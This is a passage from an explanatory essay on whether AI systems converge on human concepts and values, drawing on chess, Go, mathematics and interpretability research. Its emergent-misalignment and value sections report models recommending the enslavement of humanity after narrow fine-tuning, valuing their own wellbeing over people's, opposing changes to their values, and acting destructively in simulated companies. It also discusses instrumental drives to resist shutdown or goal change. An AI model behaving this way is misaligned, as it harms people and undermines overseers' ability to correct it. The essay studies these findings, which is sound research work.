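Schut and colleagues based their novelty test on a count of dimensions. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activity spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human ones. AlphaZero's positions were not themselves more varied (they spanned 728 dimensions, and the human ones 730), so the difference arose inside the network.

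This test gives indirect evidence that a concept is new to humans. Both sets of positions went through AlphaZero's network, so the test shows that the concept is more prominent in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. A grandmaster might have the same idea but seldom reach a position that calls for it.

The final step was to teach the concepts to four of the world's best chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

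| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The published table gives the last gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.)

Their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because results this mixed across 13 concepts can't have a standard error below about 0.32. Even with a standard error of 0.32, a gain this large would happen by chance only about one time in fifty if the teaching had no effect.

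A bigger problem is that Schut and colleagues had no control group for the grandmasters, though they did compare their AI pupil with one taught from random AlphaZero positions. They acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, but they think top players do this anyway.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster immediately moved a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to threaten a knight, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance slightly exposed the opponent's king. In one continuation, this let AlphaZero give up its queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses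 and sacrificing queens, but hardly anyone would give up a queen for a slow, long-term advantage. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

Another concept involved playing for space on the board while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the teaching, but rejected its move in a later puzzle.

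The longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), suggests why AlphaZero's chess ideas differ from human ones. Beginners learn rules such as "bring your king to safety", which affect what they consider for the rest of their lives, but AlphaZero never learned such rules. It also trained against an equally strong opponent, with no reward for winning quickly, whereas people get tired and often choose simpler positions where they are less likely to make a mistake. These explanations fit Kulveit's view, since AlphaZero and people play the same game under different pressures.

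AlphaZero probably had concepts that some of the best human players lacked and could partly learn from a handful of examples. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction and had already discarded any they couldn't teach to another network.

### A superhuman player that misses a simple trap

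In 2016, AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) take the move as a sign that AlphaGo had a concept that people had not thought of.

Superhuman Go programs also lack a concept that ordinary players have. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker played poorly by normal standards but won more than 97 per cent of its games. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it could no longer save those stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Further training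 on such positions protected KataGo against the original attack, but newly trained attackers still beat it.

People apply the idea of a group in danger to rings as readily as to any other shape. KataGo's version works in almost every normal game but apparently doesn't extend to rings, much as an image classifier's concept of an apple fails on a subtly altered photograph. KataGo is hard to place on Olah's curve because it is far above human level at Go overall but below it at judging rings.

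### Can mathematicians follow AI proofs?

Mathematical proofs are another test, because experts can read a proof and report whether its ideas are familiar. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by one of its models. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, reported that almost no human had understood any of the proofs yet (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

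One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large sets of equations of the form *xᵢ* − *xⱼ* = *b*, in arithmetic that wraps around at some large prime number. The conjecture is that, even when some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1 per cent is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

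Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. The proof relies on a new code, a way of writing information with built-in redundancy. On the first evening, Moshkovitz compared this code with the ones specialists normally use and called it "some alien craziness". By the end of October, as Aaronson reported in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), Moshkovitz had studied the proof with several colleagues and an AI model and was giving talks on it. The summary of one talk describes the main innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard tool in the field, so within a month an expert could explain the new code as a variation on one that specialists already knew.

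Some of the strangeness came from the writing, since a badly written proof can seem alien even when its ideas are not. Moshkovitz complained that the paper cited irrelevant work and did not explain how it got around known impossibility results.

Mathematicians also now understand the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which an AI system found in November on the third day of its search. The conjecture is that if a polynomial of degree *d* turns a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1, and that number varies by a reasonable amount, then at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it. The size of this influence depends on *d* but not on the number of bits. It follows that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, human experts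 have gone through the proof and understood it. InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that four researchers who had earlier proved a special case are preparing a shorter version.

Other proofs have been harder to relate to existing mathematics. Another OpenAI result shows that when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning every copy shrinks exponentially. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that OpenAI's proof is correct but can't connect its ideas with any known theory, and asks whether other experts recognise the calculations.

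The longest proof may take much more work to understand. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading one line per second without a break would take about 200 days. But a proof's length is a poor measure of how unfamiliar its ideas are, since Lean proofs include steps that people would normally skip, and a long proof may contain only a few new ideas.

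Like AlphaZero's chess, the two proofs that experts have absorbed contain ideas that are new to people but that people can understand. However, the proofs are not a fair sample, because both attracted the leading specialists in their fields. On Kulveit's view, mathematics is also where humans and AI systems are most likely to share concepts, and these models had learned from human mathematics.

A finished proof also doesn't show how the model found it, just as Claude's account of carrying the 1 didn't show how it had added the numbers. A model might search for a proof using concepts nobody would recognise, then write the result in terms mathematicians can follow and Lean can check.

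### New words for machine concepts

If some machine concepts have no human equivalent, describing them with existing words will distort them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words instead. For example, researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, to remind people that it may differ from sentiment in ways they haven't yet discovered. A single word is also easier to reuse than a long description, as when people who have the word "house" form "houseboat".

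They assume that human and machine concepts differ, and argue that larger models are unlikely to close the gap. They write that models seemed to be converging on human concepts while they were catching up with people, but that superhuman models will probably move away from those concepts again. This prediction is close to Olah's conjecture.

One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word. Each training example has a request containing the word and two answers, one that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. With training, the vector comes to represent whatever distinguishes the two kinds of answer.

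Hewitt and colleagues first used this to teach human concepts to Gemma, a small Google model. In their tests, Gemma never kept to a requested length of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, but it often did when the request included a new word for keeping to a length. Another new word stood for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number. With the new word, its guesses varied much more.

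They also tried the opposite direction, from machine to human, by training a word on answers that Gemma itself had rated high or low. Requests for answers that were "extremely" this word produced effusive ones, which Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. Answers to requests for the opposite averaged 3.2, and one request, for a tiramisu recipe, produced a refusal on safety grounds. This tells us a little about which answers Gemma rates highly, but humans already have the concept of effusiveness.

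A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers. On average, the words moved Gemma's answers 92 per cent of the way from its usual behaviour to the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and used its explanations in place of the word. Full descriptions, which another model had compiled from Gemma's replies, moved the answers 83 per cent of the way, while the best single-word synonyms moved them 39 per cent.

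Some of the synonyms were odd, such as "lack", which Gemma suggested for a word that stood for one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. "Lack" is a small but direct example of what Hewitt and colleagues call a *machine-only synonym*, a word with a meaning that models share and people don't. The two models may share this meaning because both come from Google and probably learned from similar data. A person given the same request might also guess that the answer should be short.

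Almost all the concepts in these experiments were human ones that the researchers chose in advance. The closest to a real machine concept was that of an answer to which a stronger Gemini model would give a higher probability than a reference answer, a property that people can't easily see. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when given a word for this concept, compared with 28 per cent when given five examples. This shows that Gemma could learn another model's concept, but the experiment did not test whether people could learn it too, as the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts.

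## From shared knowledge to shared goals

An AI system that had all our concepts and reasoned exactly as we do might still have different goals. A farmer and a birdwatcher, for example, might study the same flood map and agree that opening a sluice gate will probably flood a meadow. Even with a better map, the farmer would want the gate shut to save the hay, and the birdwatcher would want it open to bring in wading birds.

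The main argument that convergence stops before values is that events can show that a prediction is wrong, but not that a goal is. Anyone who expects a meadow to stay dry learns they were wrong when it floods, so people who keep watching should end up with much the same forecast, but nothing they see there can show that hay matters more than birds.

Decision theory makes the same separation. An agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

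Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*)

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*. P is how likely the agent thinks each outcome is, and U is how much the agent wants it. Evidence changes P through Bayes' rule, which doesn't mention U. Suppose both people think the meadow has a 90 per cent chance of flooding if the gate is open and 10 per cent if it is shut. If the farmer gives a dry meadow a utility of 1 and a flooded one 0, shutting the gate is worth 0.9 and opening it 0.1. For the birdwatcher, who has the opposite utilities, the two numbers swap. If they had no idea what the gate did, neither would care about it, so their shared knowledge is what brings them into conflict.

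Training corrects an AI system's behaviour, but its developers choose what counts as an error. A chess program trained to lose would need to know nearly as much about threats and exposed kings as one trained to win.

The argument goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) drew on Hume for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent has for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. On this view, a superintelligent system could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent system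 with a strong desire to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if some beliefs, such as beliefs about what is truly good, motivate an agent by themselves. An extremely intelligent agent might never form those beliefs, or it might have a stronger desire that overrides them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner.

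The thesis is only about which minds are possible. It implies that shared knowledge does not guarantee shared goals, but the two could still usually go together in systems that learn from people.

### Three claims about values

When people say that AI systems share our values, they may mean any of three things:

1. AI systems represent the things people care about, such as pain, friendship and money.
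2. They represent human values as a concept, so they can predict what people will find right or wrong.
3. Human values move them to act.

The first two are also true of a skilled con artist, who knows what victims love and what would outrage them, and uses that knowledge to rob them.

Wentworth separates the first claim from the other two. Wentworth has estimated at least an 85 per cent chance that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions, meaning concepts that a wide range of minds would adopt. Wentworth is less sure that the values themselves are, mainly because they differ so much between distant cultures. Two people can have the same concepts of liberty and safety and still disagree about whether the law should make them wear a seat belt.

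There is good evidence for the second claim in language models, with one complication. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) used 17 actions, from terrible to admirable, each written in four versions with more and more grammatical mistakes. People and models rated the sentences for morality and, separately, for grammar. The moral ratings from three open-weight models correlated with the human ones at 0.91 to 0.98.

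However, people judged grammar separately from morality, while many of the models did not. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.05 for people but 0.33 to 0.46 for four of the public models. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, one model gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning children −3.77 and a sentence about funding clean water 9.29. When the researchers reversed the direction in the models' activity that represents morality, the grammar ratings became more accurate. The company-run models in the study did not confuse morality with grammar, but several of them rated objects as worth less money when the surrounding sentence described something morally wrong.

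These models therefore rank actions much as people do, but moral value also affects their judgements in cases where it wouldn't affect people's. If sharing a concept means drawing the same conclusions from it, the models only partly share our concepts.

The third claim, about shared goals, is much harder to test. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models develop separate directions for different moral concerns during their initial training on text, and that changing these directions predictably changes their moral behaviour. The models' moral concepts therefore affect what they do. But a con artist would also behave differently if you altered their idea of what people find wrong, so the experiment leaves open whether the models care about what those concepts describe.

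### Learning motives from human writing

Human writing records choices and plans as well as facts, so a language model learns about both from the same text. The argument from Hume assumes that a system gets its facts and its goals from different places, which is not quite true of these models. To predict how a kind person's letter continues, a model has to learn what a kind person would do. When the model writes such a letter itself, its prediction becomes its action. Training on the text corrects a wrong guess about what someone would want just as it corrects a wrong guess about the capital of France.

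So there is an error signal for goals, but it corrects only what the model has learned about other people's goals. The same text includes cruel letters, and a good predictor has to be able to write those too.

Bostrom similarly foresaw that an AI made directly from a human template might inherit its motives, although the copying could easily corrupt them. He had in mind a detailed simulation of one person's brain, whereas a language model is a much looser copy, made from what many people chose to write down. Still, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the text about AI in a model's initial training affects the model's default behavior.

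AI systems may also come to share some human goals because those goals are useful to almost any agent. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*. An agent with a goal for the future has a reason to stay in existence until then, and to stop anyone from changing that goal. People also try to stay alive, so an AI that avoided being switched off would resemble us in that respect. But agents can share a goal and still conflict, as when two countries go to war over a river they both want. The resemblance is also limited, because most people value their own survival for its own sake, while a program might let itself be deleted if an exact copy could finish the job.

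Moral concepts may be convergent for a similar reason. Any group whose members depend on one another does better with rules against theft and broken promises, whatever the group is trying to achieve. One commenter on Kulveit's post argues that ideas like "good" suit intelligent primates that live in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, we would expect every human culture to have these ideas, but intelligent insects that lived in colonies might not. A language model has never lived in a human group, but it has learned from people who have, and that may be enough to give it these concepts.

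### Goodness under strong optimisation

Kulveit worries that a model's concept of goodness could pass ordinary tests and still fail under strong optimisation. Suppose the model's idea of goodness matches ours except on one in a million possible actions, which it wrongly rates above all the others. If we test it on 1,000 actions chosen at random, we have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding such a mistake. If the model searches ten million actions for the one it rates highest, it will come across about ten of these wrongly rated actions and choose one.

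This can happen without anyone trying to fool the system. Kulveit points out that image classifiers also go wrong when a program searches for the most apple-like image possible. Kulveit therefore worries about more reinforcement learning, because it optimises harder for whatever concept the model has.

Whether strong optimisation is dangerous depends on the kind of error. Suppose the model's rating of each action is its true value plus a small random error, both follow bell curves, and the error's variance is a tenth of the true value's. Then about 91 per cent of the chosen action's apparent advantage will be real on average, however long the search. The danger comes from errors that are rare and large. Adversarial examples show that vision networks have such errors. They are harder to look for in a concept of goodness, because people disagree much more about hard moral cases than about whether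 something is an apple.

Human ideas of goodness may have the same flaw. People have done terrible things in pursuit of a simple idea of the good. But they could consider only a limited number of options, and others could often see that something had gone wrong.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a little extra training on one narrow task could make a helpful model behave maliciously well beyond that task. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for code, with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and even recommended enslaving humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

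Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with four models. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on secure code. GPT-4o then scored each model's answers to eight open-ended questions, where 100 is fully aligned:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
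| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

The four models also answered 228 exam questions from 57 subjects. None had a statistically detectable loss of knowledge after training on insecure code. GPT-4o's and Qwen3's scores each fell by about 2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. The test could have missed a small loss, but a small loss would hardly explain such a large change in behavior.

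A small change inside a model may be enough to make it misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare misaligned and well-behaved versions of four models. On average, 7 to 27 per cent of the features became more or less active. This share is small partly because a sparse autoencoder uses few features at a time and the comparison covered only 44 prompts.

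They then ran a more informative experiment, adding the direction for a single feature to the activity at one layer of a well-behaved version of Google's Gemma 3. The feature normally responds to attempts to make a model drop its safety rules. Adding it made 62 per cent of the model's answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning had never produced more than 35 per cent in any model. Subtracting a suitable feature from a misaligned Gemma 2 model reduced its rate of misaligned answers to about 1 per cent. Features chosen at random had almost no effect.

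No similarity score computed at that layer could detect the change. The researchers added the same vector **c** at every position in the text, which leaves the difference between any two inputs as it was:

(**x**ᵢ + **c**) − (**x**ⱼ + **c**) = **x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ

Adding **c** leaves all distances the same, so RSA and neighbour overlap are both 1. CKA is also 1, because it subtracts the average vector first, which removes **c**. By all three scores, the helpful model and the malicious one have identical representations at this layer. They also have the same weights, which makes this case a bigger problem for the convergence argument than two networks with different readouts. The scores could fall in later layers, which respond to the added vector.

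Fine-tuning changes more than one vector, but the amount of internal change is a poor guide to behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) followed models through repeated rounds of misalignment and realignment. Their representations kept drifting back and forth, whether the models were becoming more or less aligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), however, found that fine-tuning moved the representations of unrelated test questions in much the same directions as those of the training questions, which may be why the bad behaviour spreads.

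### A villain from human stories

One explanation of emergent misalignment supports the idea that models learn human motives from text. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. A feature they called a "toxic persona" controlled the misalignment most strongly. According to Costa and Vicente, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the text the model was first trained on. Training on a further 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

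On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people from human writing. Later training selects a helpful assistant from among them, and fine-tuning on insecure code shifts the model towards a villain. If the account is right, the misaligned model isn't alien, because people invented both characters, though it could still harm people. The assistant and the villain also draw on the same knowledge, as the argument from Hume would lead us to expect.

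Vetter and colleagues found partial support. The features that caused misalignment in their models were most active on web stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Zhang and colleagues misaligned models with human-written text, the lowest-rated answers from an online chemistry forum. The question-and-answer form may matter as much as the content.

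Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They measured how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's representations. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, and the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73. When they simply told models to act evil, the correlation was inconsistent and averaged close to zero.

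They also found no single direction for misalignment. One model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing the direction taken from that model cut the rate to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction taken from a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent.

A person with new malicious goals would presumably pursue them at every opportunity. These models act maliciously mainly when a question resembles their training data, which looks more like a bad habit spreading to similar cases than a new goal. The experiments clearly show that a model's behavior can change a great deal while its knowledge stays much the same. They are weaker evidence about goals, because it isn't clear that either version of the model has stable goals.

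Greater capability doesn't seem to protect models from emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models and found no clear relationship between their size and how easily fine-tuning misaligned them, though it warns that some of the apparent misalignment may reflect lost capability. Better initial training doesn't seem to help either. All four models in *Alignment Pretraining* became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including those that had behaved best beforehand.

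### Do larger models want the same things?

If nothing corrects goals, we might expect different models to have different preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found the opposite. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They assumed that a model's utility for each outcome varies around an average *μ* with variance *σ*². The chance that it prefers *x* to *y* is then

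P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in less than 1 per cent of triples. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If so, the similarity doesn't show that the world itself pushes different minds towards the same goals.

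People would also not recognise some of the shared preferences as their own. The researchers asked GPT-4o about different numbers of lives in each country and fitted a curve, U = *a* ln *N* + *b*, to each country's results. They then compared the curves to work out how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one life in another. It would have traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but also to future changes in their own values.

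These preferences come from forced choices between "A" and "B", which may not reveal much about what a model would do. Mazeika and colleagues sensibly asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, but this makes a model that always answers "A" look exactly indifferent. Larger models may therefore seem to have firmer preferences partly because their answers depend more on the content of the options and less on their order. The researchers also acknowledge that a model may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly, and it isn't obvious why the utility curves should be better evidence of its values than the denial. However, when they could answer freely, the largest models chose the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

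In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared stated values with choices more directly. They gave ten leading American and Chinese models 3,000 situations in which people had asked for advice on Reddit, measured which values the models' choices reflected, and also gave the models a standard questionnaire about values. The correlation between the values a model reported and those its choices reflected was only 0.3, not much lower than the 0.4 found for people.

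The models' choices were almost identical to one another, with correlations close to 1. Correlations between the 55 people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues attribute the models' agreement to alignment training, in which companies teach models how to behave. The variation among people is a problem for the claim that AI systems are converging on human values, because people don't share a single set of values.

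A model's choice of advice also may not predict how it will act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on models that carry out tasks by themselves, reports that the gap between moral judgement and behaviour widens sharply in such systems. In simulated companies, models that did well on tests of moral judgement could still act destructively when they faced conflicting goals or social pressure.

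## Rival explanations and the weight of convergence evidence

Two students who give the same answers in an exam may both have understood the subject, or they may have read the same textbook, learned the same method from the same teacher, or faced only easy questions. Similarly, AI systems with similar features may have discovered how the world is structured, but they also learn from data that people made, share much of their design and training, and are usually compared on items that people chose. Each of these rival explanations makes different predictions from convergence driven by the world itself.

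### Data that people made

Two large random samples of photographs show the same world, even if they have no images in common. If networks converge because their data show the same world, networks trained on these samples should end up alike whether or not the samples overlap. If they converge because they share training images, their similarity should rise with the overlap.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks and varied the share of training examples the two networks shared, from none to all. CKA rose steadily with the overlap for image classifiers and small language models, even on kinds of data that neither network had trained on. The trend was less consistent for networks that learned to compress and rebuild images. The effect may shrink as datasets grow, because the quirks of small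 samples would average out in larger ones, but the researchers lacked the computing power to check this.

Larger datasets might not solve the problem, because nearly all of them come from people. Critics of the convergence hypotheses point out that cameras and microphones record roughly what human eyes and ears can detect, and that people then decide what is worth photographing, describing and keeping. On this view, vision and language models represent cars similarly because people both photographed the cars and wrote about them. These critics accept that networks converge, but think they converge on the world at human scale, as people record it. A network trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics, or on the distribution of dark matter, might develop concepts with no human counterpart.

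Defenders reply that narrow datasets can't test their claim. They expect convergence in the limit, when a capable system learns from photographs, satellite images, medical scans, protein structures and all other kinds of data together. Broader data should increase convergence because each source fills gaps in the others.

The critics have two answers. The first is that the combined collection would still contain only what people had chosen to measure, with instruments built on human theories. The second is that there may be no single physical picture to converge on. For example, ray optics treats light as straight lines, which works well for designing a lens. It should follow from wave optics when the wavelength is very small. But at a caustic, such as the bright curve that sunlight makes inside a coffee cup, ray optics predicts infinite brightness. The real curve has finite brightness and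 fine fringes, and explaining it takes ideas from both theories. A learner that knew only about rays would need new concepts to explain the curve. The critics conclude that broader data might produce separate representations, each suited to its own scale.

The first answer seems too strong, because people have developed useful concepts for things well beyond their senses. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that attributes shared concepts to similarities between the learners, a defender of natural abstractions notes that humans can't see infrared or radio waves but found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. The second answer doesn't account for the possibility that different learners share the same patchwork. Physicists everywhere use rays for lenses and waves for interference fringes, even though the two theories don't fit together smoothly. The critics therefore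 have a better case against a single true representation of reality than against the idea that capable learners will resemble one another.

### Shared design and training

If a shared design produces the similarity, networks should already show it before they learn anything. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* gives a specific version of this prediction for object recognition. If built-in structure accounts for most of the ability, untrained networks should recognise objects as well as trained ones, and untrained networks with many layers should do better than those with few.

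Shared design explains some of the similarity. Usama and Chang found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones. In the experiments of Raugel and colleagues, the vision model DINOv3 had about a third of its final correlation with brain recordings before any training. But a shared design can't explain why, after training, the model's first layers matched the brain's early responses and its last layers matched the late ones. Before training, the deepest layers tended to predict the earliest responses best.

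A more striking claim for design has not held up well. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported that a small untrained network matched recordings from people's primary visual cortex better than a trained version did when images were 224 pixels wide, but not when they were 32 pixels wide, the size used in training. Even the untrained network's correlation was only 0.053. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) reported that the result also depended on how researchers set the averages that some layers use to rescale a network's activity. Networks collect these averages during training, so for an untrained network researchers must either keep the default values or calculate averages from sample images. The reported advantage came from a network with the default values.

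The best evidence against design as the main cause comes from Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The most brain-like dimensions were the ones that very different networks shared. If a particular design made networks brain-like, those dimensions should have appeared only in networks with that design.

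However, when Chen and Bonner reduced each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions, its similarity to the brain changed little. We would expect this if networks and brains shared only a coarse picture of the world. It is also unclear whether the shared dimensions reflect categories of objects or simpler properties such as edges and colours. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* lists this as an open question.

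Similar training tasks are another possible cause. Li and colleagues tested this by training pairs of networks on images of coloured shapes and digits. The pairs ranged from no task overlap, where one network named the shape and the other the digit, to full overlap, where both named the shape, digit and colour. CKA rose with task overlap, even though every network saw the same images. Both sides can accept this result, because the Platonic Representation Hypothesis also says that systems converge as they learn more of the same tasks. The two sides disagree about what happens to systems with different goals as those systems become more capable.

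*Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates the disagreement with two programs that can each change the colours of 36 squares in a grid. The first scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the second for making the border white and the middle black. Both programs have to be short, so they can't list what to do for every square. The first would probably develop a concept of the top half and the second a concept of the border, although they see the same grid in the same way.

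One commenter replies that if both programs played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. The defender of natural abstractions agrees that narrow systems may use different concepts, but expects general and highly capable ones to use nearly all the natural concepts in their environment, whatever their goals. If they didn't, that would count against the natural abstractions hypothesis. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by contrast, predicts that some systematic differences should remain. It holds that a system's representations depend on what it can sense, understand and act on, so two systems are alike only as far as these constraints overlap.

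### Test items that people chose

If the choice of test items produces the similarity, changing the items should change how similar two systems look. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. The similarity scores varied considerably between sets, especially for pairs of models that were moderately similar on average. What a model was trained to do affected how consistent its scores were, while its design and size mattered little. A similarity score from one set of images may therefore not apply to the same two models on another set.

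People also tend to choose items that make sense to them. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn that the human point of view can bias how researchers interpret such comparisons, and recommend analytical tools to counter this.

Galaxies are a useful alternative to everyday objects because nobody designed or arranged them for a photograph. *The Platonic Universe* (UniverseTBD, 2025) tested eleven families of models on telescope data without further training on astronomy. Its results supported the weaker "Aristotelian" claim that networks agree on which items are neighbours, rather than the full Platonic one.

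*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, tested whether such agreement is useful. It compared 36 models' representations of galaxy images from one telescope with representations of other telescopes' observations of the same galaxies. All 139 comparisons showed more neighbour overlap than chance, even after a correction for picking the best layer. Similarity thus extends well beyond items that people find familiar. But larger models were no better aligned, and when both observations were images, the same network processed both, which makes agreement easier to achieve than between separately trained networks.

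Duraphe and colleagues then trained a simple formula to read a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light, from a network's activity. They scored the formula with

*R*² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the true values)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. On new galaxies from the same survey, the average score was 0.50. When they applied the formula to the other telescope's images, every score was negative, with a median of −1.43. The typical squared error was therefore about 2.4 times that of guessing the average.

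The network's representations gave galaxies similar neighbours in both sets of images but encoded redshift differently in each. This difference may be less serious than it sounds, because adding the same vector to every representation can ruin a formula's redshift predictions without changing the distances between representations. A small adjustment for each telescope might fix much of the problem. Still, the result shows that neighbour overlap guarantees little about how a representation can be used.

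### How much should similarity change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule shows how the rival explanations affect the argument. If *E* is the evidence and *H* is one of several hypotheses, then

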